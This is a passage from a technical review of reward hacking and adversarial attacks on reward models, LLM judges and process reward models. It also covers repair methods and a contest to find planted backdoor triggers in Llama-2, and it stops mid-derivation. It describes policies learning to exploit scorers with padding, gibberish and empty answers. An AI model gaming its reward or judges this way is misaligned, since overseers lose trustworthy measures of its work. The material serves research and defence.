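Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), got better results by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They trained a convolutional network and a mixed network on a million human games, then had each play the original cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of its games and the mixed network lost 24 per cent. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which stones would survive, so better judgement of the rings probably explains at least part of the improvement. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo's defences had also looked strong until someone trained a new adversary against them.

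KataGo's developers have continued to train it on known blind spots, through 2025 according to a note on its *Extra Networks* page. In July 2026 they released the first official version that supports transformers, and in late August they began switching its self-play training to transformers. KataGo's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer.

The release notes describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but don't mention cyclic attacks. Apparently no one has published a test of a newly trained adversary against these networks. Such a test would be informative because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated was small and had never trained on examples of the attack, whereas KataGo's developers have been collecting such examples since 2022.

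## Reward models that score gibberish above good answers

KataGo's value head misjudged rings of stones, and the adversary found that weakness without looking at the value head's estimates. Errors are easier to find when a language model is trained on a reward model's scores, because training favours any answer the reward model overrates. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns a high score without doing the task well, and *over-optimisation* when more training keeps raising the score while the answers get worse.

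### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the experimenters used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

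They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes $n$ answers, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score. This shifts the distribution of answers by a known KL divergence, $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

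$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty) measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Take best-of-$n$ sampling with the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
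|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, but the proxy's score rises all the way down the table. A developer who watched only the proxy would choose among 60,000 answers and get worse results than by choosing among ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early, in that it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. This last result may depend on the training settings.

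Gao and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the answers became unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the proxy learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped improving them. Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Answers that score two points above average are then only one point better than average in true quality, on average, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

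### What later work changed

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and they gave no clean rule for how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

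where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

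Later work also showed that an imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers correctly, so using it to choose between them does no harm.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested this on a task where a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. A language model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request behind the decision. The researchers trained the model against deliberately flawed checkers. One checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so naming irrelevant ones did not lower the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, for example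 by naming eight features where three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.87.

Checkers whose errors mostly preserved the ranking did no harm. The padding checker lowered the true score in every repeat, but by varying amounts. The experiment used small models on a narrow task, and most of the checkers were programs rather than learned reward models.

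*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the original reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not remove overoptimization.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps, but each additional round helps less. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula gives an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. Going from one stage to two then helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in later experiments. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead use a few trusted labels to set the weights of several models when choosing among answers.

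### Which errors ordinary training finds

A policy can exploit an error only if some of its answers already contain it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, turn this into a forecast. Let $f$ be a feature of an answer, such as its number of headings, and $r$ its reward. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the average of $f$ changes by about

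$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,r),$$

with the covariance taken among answers to the same prompt. If the answers with more headings tend to score higher, headings become more common, whether or not they caused the higher scores. If no answer has any headings, the covariance is zero and training does nothing to introduce them.

To test the rule, the experimenters made copies of a reward model that valued headings, lists and closing summaries more or less than the original did. They forecast the effects before training any policy on the copies. They got the direction right for all 20 changes where the forecasts were consistent across starting policies, and the forecasts explained 82 per cent of the size of the response.

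The starting policies had trained for 600 steps on the original reward model. Their answers averaged about 16 headings or bold phrases and 15 list markers, and the reward model rated them about 0.7 standard deviations higher than stronger judges did. The strength of the KL penalty affected how far a policy eventually moved in response to a change in the reward, but not how quickly it first responded.

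A similar error reached a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers containing these words above other answers to the same task. Only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers used that personality, but they contained two thirds of all mentions of goblins.

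The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training data. The words were harmless and easy to spot, but OpenAI began training another model before it found the cause.

### An attacker trained on nothing but the score

Zhang and colleagues looked for reward model errors far outside the readable text where the errors involving headings and goblins occur. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The attacker was a language model, and a fixed transformation turned whatever it wrote into gibberish before the reward model scored it. They trained the attacker with GRPO to raise that score, with access only to the reward model's scores.

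The training used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The test used 100 other prompts, with eight answers to each. The table gives the mean score and, in brackets, the share of answers that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The two versions of the attack used different transformations. The second target was a related reward model built on Qwen.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
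|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Attack, first version | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attack, second version | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

The second version scores 26 points above GPT-5, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the gibberish is the preferred answer is almost 1.

The high scores depend on particular patterns that the attacker found through training. The random tokens rule out the simplest alternative, that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. They also rule out length as the whole cause, because the random strings were as long as the longest answers the attacker could write. The transformation alone was not enough either, since before training the second version of the attack scored −18.15 on average, and about 1 per cent of its answers beat GPT-5's.

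The first version's score still depended on length. When the experimenters cut its answers to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score stayed below GPT-5's. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A developer who tested the reward model only on short gibberish would have missed the problem, as would one who relied on its first-place ranking on RewardBench 2.

### Would ordinary training find the gibberish?

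The attack proves that these errors exist and that someone who sees only scores can find them. Ordinary RLHF would probably not reach them, because a policy that starts from readable text almost never writes such gibberish. With none in its samples, the covariance is zero. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by transforming the text.

They also switched off the KL penalty, which would have been another obstacle. Suppose the original model gives each token of a gibberish answer a probability of one in 1,000. For a model that always writes the same 2,048 tokens, the logarithm in the penalty is then about 14,100. The strongest attack scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers, so any penalty weight above roughly 0.002 would cancel its advantage. The actual gibberish answers are repetitive and therefore easier to predict, so their penalty would be somewhat smaller.

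Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, made a similar calculation with measured probabilities. They searched for strings that an older reward model scored highly. A chatbot that used the best of these strings in 1 per cent of its answers would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same divergence, best-of-$n$ sampling could choose from about 1.7 million normal answers.

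But the penalty works only if greatly overrated answers are rare enough. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets 1,000 points too many. Raising the frequency of such answers to one in 100 adds almost 10 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.04. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rewards become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme, a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence. If the tail comes from scoring errors, its answers may be no better than before. The reward models they examined did not seem to have heavy tails.

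Many uses of a reward model involve no policy to penalise. For example, a developer might use the reward model to select training data from text that strangers have written. Gibberish of this kind could then be a direct threat, because the strangers can submit whatever they like.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some overrated answers are short and ordinary. Five tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000, add only about 35 to the logarithm in the penalty, compared with 14,100 for the gibberish. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found such answers by accident in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

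Researchers were training a language model with another language model as the judge. The judge was given the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and marked the response as correct or incorrect. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a generic opening phrase, which the judge kept marking as correct. The KL divergence rose sharply at the same time, which would have warned a developer who was monitoring it.

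Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, next to its agreement with people on normal answers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
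| GPT-o1 | Not given | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Not given | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |

Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched people's nearly as well as GPT-4o's did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. Agreement on normal answers is weak evidence about this weakness, because normal answers are rarely empty. These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

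Obvious remedies had mixed results. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 per cent, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4. Hiding the question, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference answer, worked much better on mathematics. It cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6 per cent to zero on one set of school problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general reasoning questions, where some answers can't be judged without the question. Zhao and colleagues got the best results by training judges on examples of empty answers.

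Their ten responses were a small sample of what judges will accept. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched automatically for short responses that a policy could plausibly write during training. It found sets that fooled six open-weight judges more than 90 per cent of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. The ten hand-picked responses fooled the judges between 54 and 72 per cent of the time.

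### Reward models that score each step

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution, which should make it harder for empty answers to score well. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three open process reward models for mathematics. Two, from Skywork, estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, much as a critic does, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The third, from Qwen, checks each step for mistakes, and the lowest step score is the solution's score.

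The testers first used white-box access to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions to new problems, the tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

They then trained a small language model with GRPO on competition problems, using only the step scores as its reward. Against the smaller Skywork model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. The problems were very hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its accuracy might have stayed low under any reward, but the rising score still wrongly indicated progress.

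Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by having its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Rewording barely affects the scores of ordinary solutions, but it lowered the policy's average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The average before training was 0.25, so 43 per cent of the gain came from style. The other 57 per cent survived rewording, but that does not mean the reasoning improved, because nearly all the answers were still wrong.

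Against the Qwen model, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single opening sentence with no mathematics, so there was no mistake for the evaluator to find. This evaluator would have seemed the most robust of the three to a developer who used only the token search.

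## Reward models used to find and repair their own errors

A developer who has found answers that a reward model overrates can label them as bad and retrain the model. Finding them is harder, because gibberish can score as well as an excellent answer, and nobody has time to read millions of high-scoring answers. Developers therefore need other evidence of whether an answer is good, so that they can search for answers where that evidence disagrees with the score.

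Four recent methods check a reward model's scores in different ways. Adv-RM, from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), uses another reward model. REFORM, from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), starts from answers that can be presumed good or bad. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) relies on the rule that damaging an answer should not raise its score.

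| Method | What guides the search | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | The scores of two reward models | An answer that scores above average on one and very low on the other |
| REFORM | The reward model's score for each possible next token | A presumably good answer that scores below a bad one, or the reverse |
| ARES | A record of which kinds of request have exposed failures so far | A harmful answer that scores well |
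| Tamber and colleagues | The score after each small edit | A rejected answer that overtakes the preferred one after edits, or any answer that gains from an irrelevant sentence |

### Two reward models that disagree

Adv-RM trains a language model, the generator, to write answers that score well on the reward model under attack, $R_1$, and badly on a second one, $R_2$. Both sets of scores are first put on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the generator's reward is

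$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is there to make any answer below the threshold worth less than any answer above it.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=1$, the generator would be rewarded only for the gap between the two reward models' scores, and they may score a good answer differently. Suppose one answer scores 3 on $R_1$ and 1 on $R_2$, and another scores 0.5 on $R_1$ and −1.5 on $R_2$. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the second answer is more likely to be bad. With $\lambda=10$, the generator's reward is −7 for the first answer and 15.5 for the second. In a controlled test, weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success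 rate from 93 to 16 per cent, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

The controlled test measured quality with a large reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The disagreement between two smaller reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the generator's answers (−0.70). A large disagreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is bad, but a small one is little evidence of quality either way. Some earlier methods subtract the disagreement from the reward throughout RLHF, and these results suggest that doing so mostly adds noise.

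Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading open reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model ranked the generator's answer above another answer and the judge ranked it below. The last column gives the result for a policy simply trained against the reward model for three times as long as was useful.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Over-trained policy, judged by people |
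|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

People judged only 50 answers per method, but the gap between Adv-RM and the over-trained policy is far too wide to be due to chance. Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model overrated answers that repeated the question, the 70-billion-parameter model overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model overrated answers without punctuation.

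To repair the reward model, a program pairs each successful attack with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labels the ordinary answer as preferred, so no person has to read either. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that one too. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent.

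### Good answers with low scores

Adv-RM finds only answers that score too high. REFORM also looks for good answers that score too low. To find them, it uses a policy trained on human preferences to propose the five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the answer so far with each token added, and REFORM picks one with a low score, giving some weight to how natural it sounds. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Because every token was one the policy considered likely, the answer should still be good. To find bad answers that score high, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks high-scoring tokens instead.

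Reward models learn to score complete answers, so their scores for partial answers are unreliable. The correct guide would be the expected score of the finished answer, which a critic estimates. Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model anyway because it needs no extra training, and they cite earlier work in which this shortcut performed well.

The program keeps a good variant only if it scores below the rejected answer in the original pair, and a bad variant only if it scores above the preferred one. It does this only for the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier experiments suggested that these influence training most. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the training set grows from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, a rival method that borrows answers from unrelated prompts, uses 340,296. According to *Teach a Reward Model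 to Correct Itself* (2025), a revised version of the paper, REFORM's reward model is more robust than RRM's despite the smaller training set.

The first experiments used Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the Anthropic data and on a second safety dataset, BeaverTails. Pathmanathan and Huang altered the test answers by padding them, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalising the harmful words. The retrained reward models kept more of their accuracy on average, though not when the harmful words were capitalised. In the published version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent and add a larger Qwen model.

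The repair slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered answers, from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on the Anthropic data and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails, or three and nine fewer correct out of 512 test pairs. These figures are for reward models trained from scratch on the enlarged dataset. As a shortcut, Pathmanathan and Huang also trained the existing BeaverTails model further on the new examples alone, but its accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing.

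REFORM and Adv-RM train reward models in partly opposite ways. Adv-RM trains the reward model to give strange answers low scores, while REFORM trains it to treat a strange version of a good answer as still good. A reward model that scores strange text well might encourage a policy to write it. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on the starting policy and the KL penalty to prevent this, and their trained policies remained as readable as before. Neither safeguard helps when a developer uses the reward model without a policy, for example to select training data.

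### When the policy and the reward model fail together

ARES tests the reward model and the policy together, because errors in the reward model cause harm through the policy. A language model called the Safety Mentor writes a harmful request in an innocent-looking setting, along with a harmful answer and a safe one. A safety classifier discards requests that are not harmful. The policy then answers the request, the judge rates that answer from 0 (safe) to 5, and the reward model scores the answers. The Mentor more often uses the kinds of request that have exposed failures.

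Liang and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

| Type | Policy | Reward model | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers safely | Scores the Mentor's harmful answer highly | Reward model |
| B | Writes a harmful answer | Scores it low | Policy |
| C | Writes a harmful answer | Scores it highly | Both |

Type C is the worst because no part of the system detects the failure, and further training makes it more frequent. Suppose the policy gives four answers to a harmful request, three refusals and one that complies. In a type B failure, the refusals might score 2 and the harmful answer −2. The mean is 1, so the harmful answer is 3 points below it and GRPO makes such answers rarer. In a type C failure, the scores are reversed. The mean is −1, so the harmful answer is 3 points above it and training makes the policy comply more often. In a type A failure, all four answers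 are refusals, so the reward model's error has no effect unless the policy later begins to write harmful answers.

ARES repairs the reward model before the policy, because training the policy first would use the faulty scores on exactly the requests where they reward harm. It retrains the reward model on failures of types A and C, then uses the repaired model to train the policy on the requests behind types B and C. Both stages also include general helpfulness examples and harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

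In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues repaired a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For comparison, they ran the same two stages on the same system with a general safety dataset.

| Test | Before repair | General safety data (10,800 pairs) | ARES (4,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: safe answers to harmful requests | 75% | 88% | 95% |
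| StrongREJECT: safe answers to harmful requests | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| XSTest: harmless requests wrongly refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU: general knowledge | 48% | 61% | 56% |

Over-refusal rose by three points, although the Qwen model as released had refused 11 per cent of the harmless requests. The harmless training examples limited this increase. Without them, safety on StrongREJECT reached 99 per cent, but the policy wrongly refused 19 per cent of harmless requests. The reward model shows a similar trade-off. Its accuracy on one difficult set of harmful requests rose from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent, while its accuracy on harmless requests fell from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent.

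In a separate test, Liang and colleagues trained the policy on 3,000 ARES requests with the original reward model, and it reached 86 per cent on HarmBench. When they repaired both the reward model and the policy, it reached 91 per cent with 2,000 examples. Repairing the reward model therefore seems to help, but the policy improved a good deal without it, presumably because the original reward model scored most of these requests correctly. Liang and colleagues report no test of the reverse order.

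A second search exposed failures with 4.3 per cent of requests, down from 63.5 per cent. The full process took about 13 hours on eight GPUs. The drop in failures is impressive, but it measures resistance only to the kinds of request that the Mentor writes. ARES covers single exchanges in ordinary language, and Liang and colleagues say it is not designed to defend against other attacks, such as nonsense strings found by optimisation.

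### Does the repair reduce reward hacking?

Resistance to an attack matters for RLHF only if the policy would otherwise have exploited the same errors. Tamber and colleagues tested both. Their training method damages an answer $y$ slightly, producing $\tilde y$, and adds a penalty if the damage raised the score:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The damage may be a typing error, a swapped word, a token chosen with the reward model's gradients, or an inserted sentence on an unrelated subject. The combined version uses all four, plus small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the network. A larger weight $w$ makes the training stronger.

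To test a reward model, a search program edits a rejected answer until it outscores the preferred one. It tries 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps, for a maximum of about 131,000 variants. The table gives success rates against a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. In the last column, success means that an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good answer.

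| Reward model's extra training | Typing errors and word swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors and word swaps | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

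Training against one attack gave only partial protection against the others, and no training stopped the attack that swaps in plausible words proposed by another language model. That attack needs only the reward model's scores, so hiding the model's weights would not have prevented it. Training did slow it, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues warn that a test with a smaller budget would have made the reward models look much safer. The combined training lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent.

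Training on paraphrases had almost no effect here, although Wu et al. (2025) found in *reWordBench* that it roughly halved the accuracy lost on difficult chat questions when the wording changed. The results probably differ because Wu et al. applied transformations chosen in advance, while the search looks for whatever edit works against the particular reward model.

For the RLHF test, Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on an ordinary reward model and another on the more robust reward model produced by the combined training. Gemini 3 Flash compared the two policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. The policy from the more robust reward model won by 46.3 to 42.6 per cent with a weak KL penalty and by 46.1 to 39.9 per cent with a stronger one, and the rest were ties. Both differences are statistically significant but small next to the effect of RLHF itself. With the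 weak penalty, the policy from the ordinary reward model beat the original Llama model by 55.5 to 39.2 per cent.

The policies trained on robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point. This is probably because they hacked the reward less, since the judge preferred them, though these reward models may also have given them less reason to change. The most strongly trained reward model predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the ordinary one, but its policy still won. So robustness seems to help RLHF in a way that ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

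The Adv-RM experiments were a more direct test because they measured quality throughout training. In the controlled setting, quality hardly declined with the repaired reward model, but its peak was only slightly higher than with an ordinary one. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The main benefit is that the developer no longer has to stop training at just the right moment. RRM also performed well in this test, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

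### Searching for planted backdoors

A reward model can also help find failures that someone has planted in a policy. A malicious annotator may label training data so that the policy obeys harmful requests when they include a secret string and behaves safely otherwise. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find such strings. The organisers planted a different string in each of five copies of Llama-2 7B and gave entrants the models, the data and a reward model trained on unpoisoned labels. The reward model scored the models' answers to requests with each entry's strings added, and the entry with the lowest average reward won.

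The reward model scored harm numerically, so the organisers could rank the entries and entrants could check any guess automatically. It was less useful for deciding what to guess. On one model, the average reward was 2.6 without a string, 2.4 with random strings and −6.1 with the planted one. On the others, random strings lowered the reward by one to three points, far less than the planted string did. A search that starts from a random guess therefore has little indication of whether it is getting closer, and each position in the string had about 32,000 possible tokens.

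The two best entries narrowed the search by comparing the five models with one another. All five came from the same base model, and the tokens in each planted string appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so they should have unusual internal representations in that model. This left the winning team with 33 to 62 candidate tokens for each of four models. The winners then used the reward model to choose among combinations. The runner-up ranked combinations by comparing the models again, which avoided running the reward model on each one. The third team mainly searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely, because that likelihood was faster to compute than the reward and provided gradients.

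| Entry | Total reward over the five models |
|---|---|
| No string | 12.0 |
| Third place | −20.4 |
| Second place | −29.7 |
| First place | −33.4 |
| Planted strings | −37.7 |

A low reward did not prove that an entrant had found the planted string. On one model, the winners' string did more harm than the planted one (−7.1 against −5.2) and shared no tokens with it. The reward model detects harm whatever its cause, so a developer can use it to check whether a model is unsafe, but not whether somebody tampered with it.

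The winning approach also depended on unusual conditions. Developers rarely have several copies of a model with different backdoors. The organisers had also poisoned 25 per cent of the data, although Rando and colleagues cite earlier work in which 5 per cent was enough. A later contest by the trading firm Jane Street used three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant reports trying prompts and activations without result, then having partial success with white-box methods.

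### Errors that the second opinion shares

The Adv-RM formula makes it possible to work out what happens when both reward models are wrong. Suppose an answer has true quality $q$, and the two models overrate it by $e_1$ and $e_2$. Above the threshold, the generator's reward is

$$(q+e_1)-\lambda(q+e_2)=-(\lambda-1)q+e_1-\lambda e_2.$$

With $\lambda=10$, a bad answer with $q=-2$ gives the generator a reward of 18 + 3 = 21 if only the first model overrates it by 3 points, but 21 − 30 = −9 if both models do. The search therefore learns to avoid shared errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

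The two models are likely to share errors when they have a common origin. In the controlled tests, both learned from the same comparisons in a different order, so a misleading pattern in the data, such as a preference for long answers, would affect both. The attacks on the large reward models hardly transferred from one to another, partly because the search had selected answers that a second reward model scored badly. The weak transfer is therefore only limited evidence that shared errors are rare.

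The judges' verdicts on those attacks provide some evidence that a judge can share a reward model's errors. Llama 405B largely agreed with people about the attacks on the Skywork model and the largest Nemotron model. But it confirmed only 24 per cent of the attacks on the reward model built on Llama 3.1 as successful, while people confirmed 83 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71 per cent. Models from the same family may miss the same errors, though nonsense in the middle of a long answer may also be hard for any language model to notice. A developer who had used Llama 405B as the only judge would have concluded that the Llama 3.1 reward model was fairly robust.

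REFORM has a different weakness. It assumes that any answer a well-trained policy could write is good. When REFORM searches for answers with low scores, the policy may write one that really is bad. REFORM would then treat the correct low score as an error and train the reward model to raise it. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini to check how often the generated answers kept their intended quality. They suggest that people could relabel the answers before training.

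For ARES, three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with every safe verdict and 96 per cent of the unsafe ones. This is good agreement, but the sample is small. Even if all 100 had been safe verdicts, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no mistakes from a judge that was wrong in 3 per cent of such verdicts. After the repair, the judge found 4.3 per cent of answers harmful, and it could be missing almost as many. The safety results on HarmBench and StrongREJECT depend on the same judge.

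The rule that Tamber and colleagues use is more dependable, because a typing error or an irrelevant sentence almost never improves an answer. But it covers fewer kinds of error. For example, it would not show that a reward model overrates headings or length, since adding a heading does not obviously make an answer worse.

The backdoor contest's design kept its reward model from sharing the backdoored models' error. The reward model had learned from clean labels, and it scored each answer alongside the original question, without the added string. In a real attack, the reward model might also learn from the poisoned labels, and it could then score harmful answers highly whenever the string was present. A developer could remove the string before scoring, as the organisers did, but only if the developer already suspected that string.

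A judge from another model family, trained on different data, should share fewer errors with the reward model. To find the errors they still share, people would have to check a sample of the answers that both rate highly, because a search for disagreement discards those answers.

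## Safety judgement inside the language model itself

A developer may be able to score a language model's answers without a separate reward model or judge. Alignment training changes the probabilities a model gives to good and bad answers, so comparing the probabilities before and after training yields a score. Researchers have also found estimates of success and signs of harm in models' internal activity.

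### The implicit reward

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$, the quantity that RLHF maximises then equals

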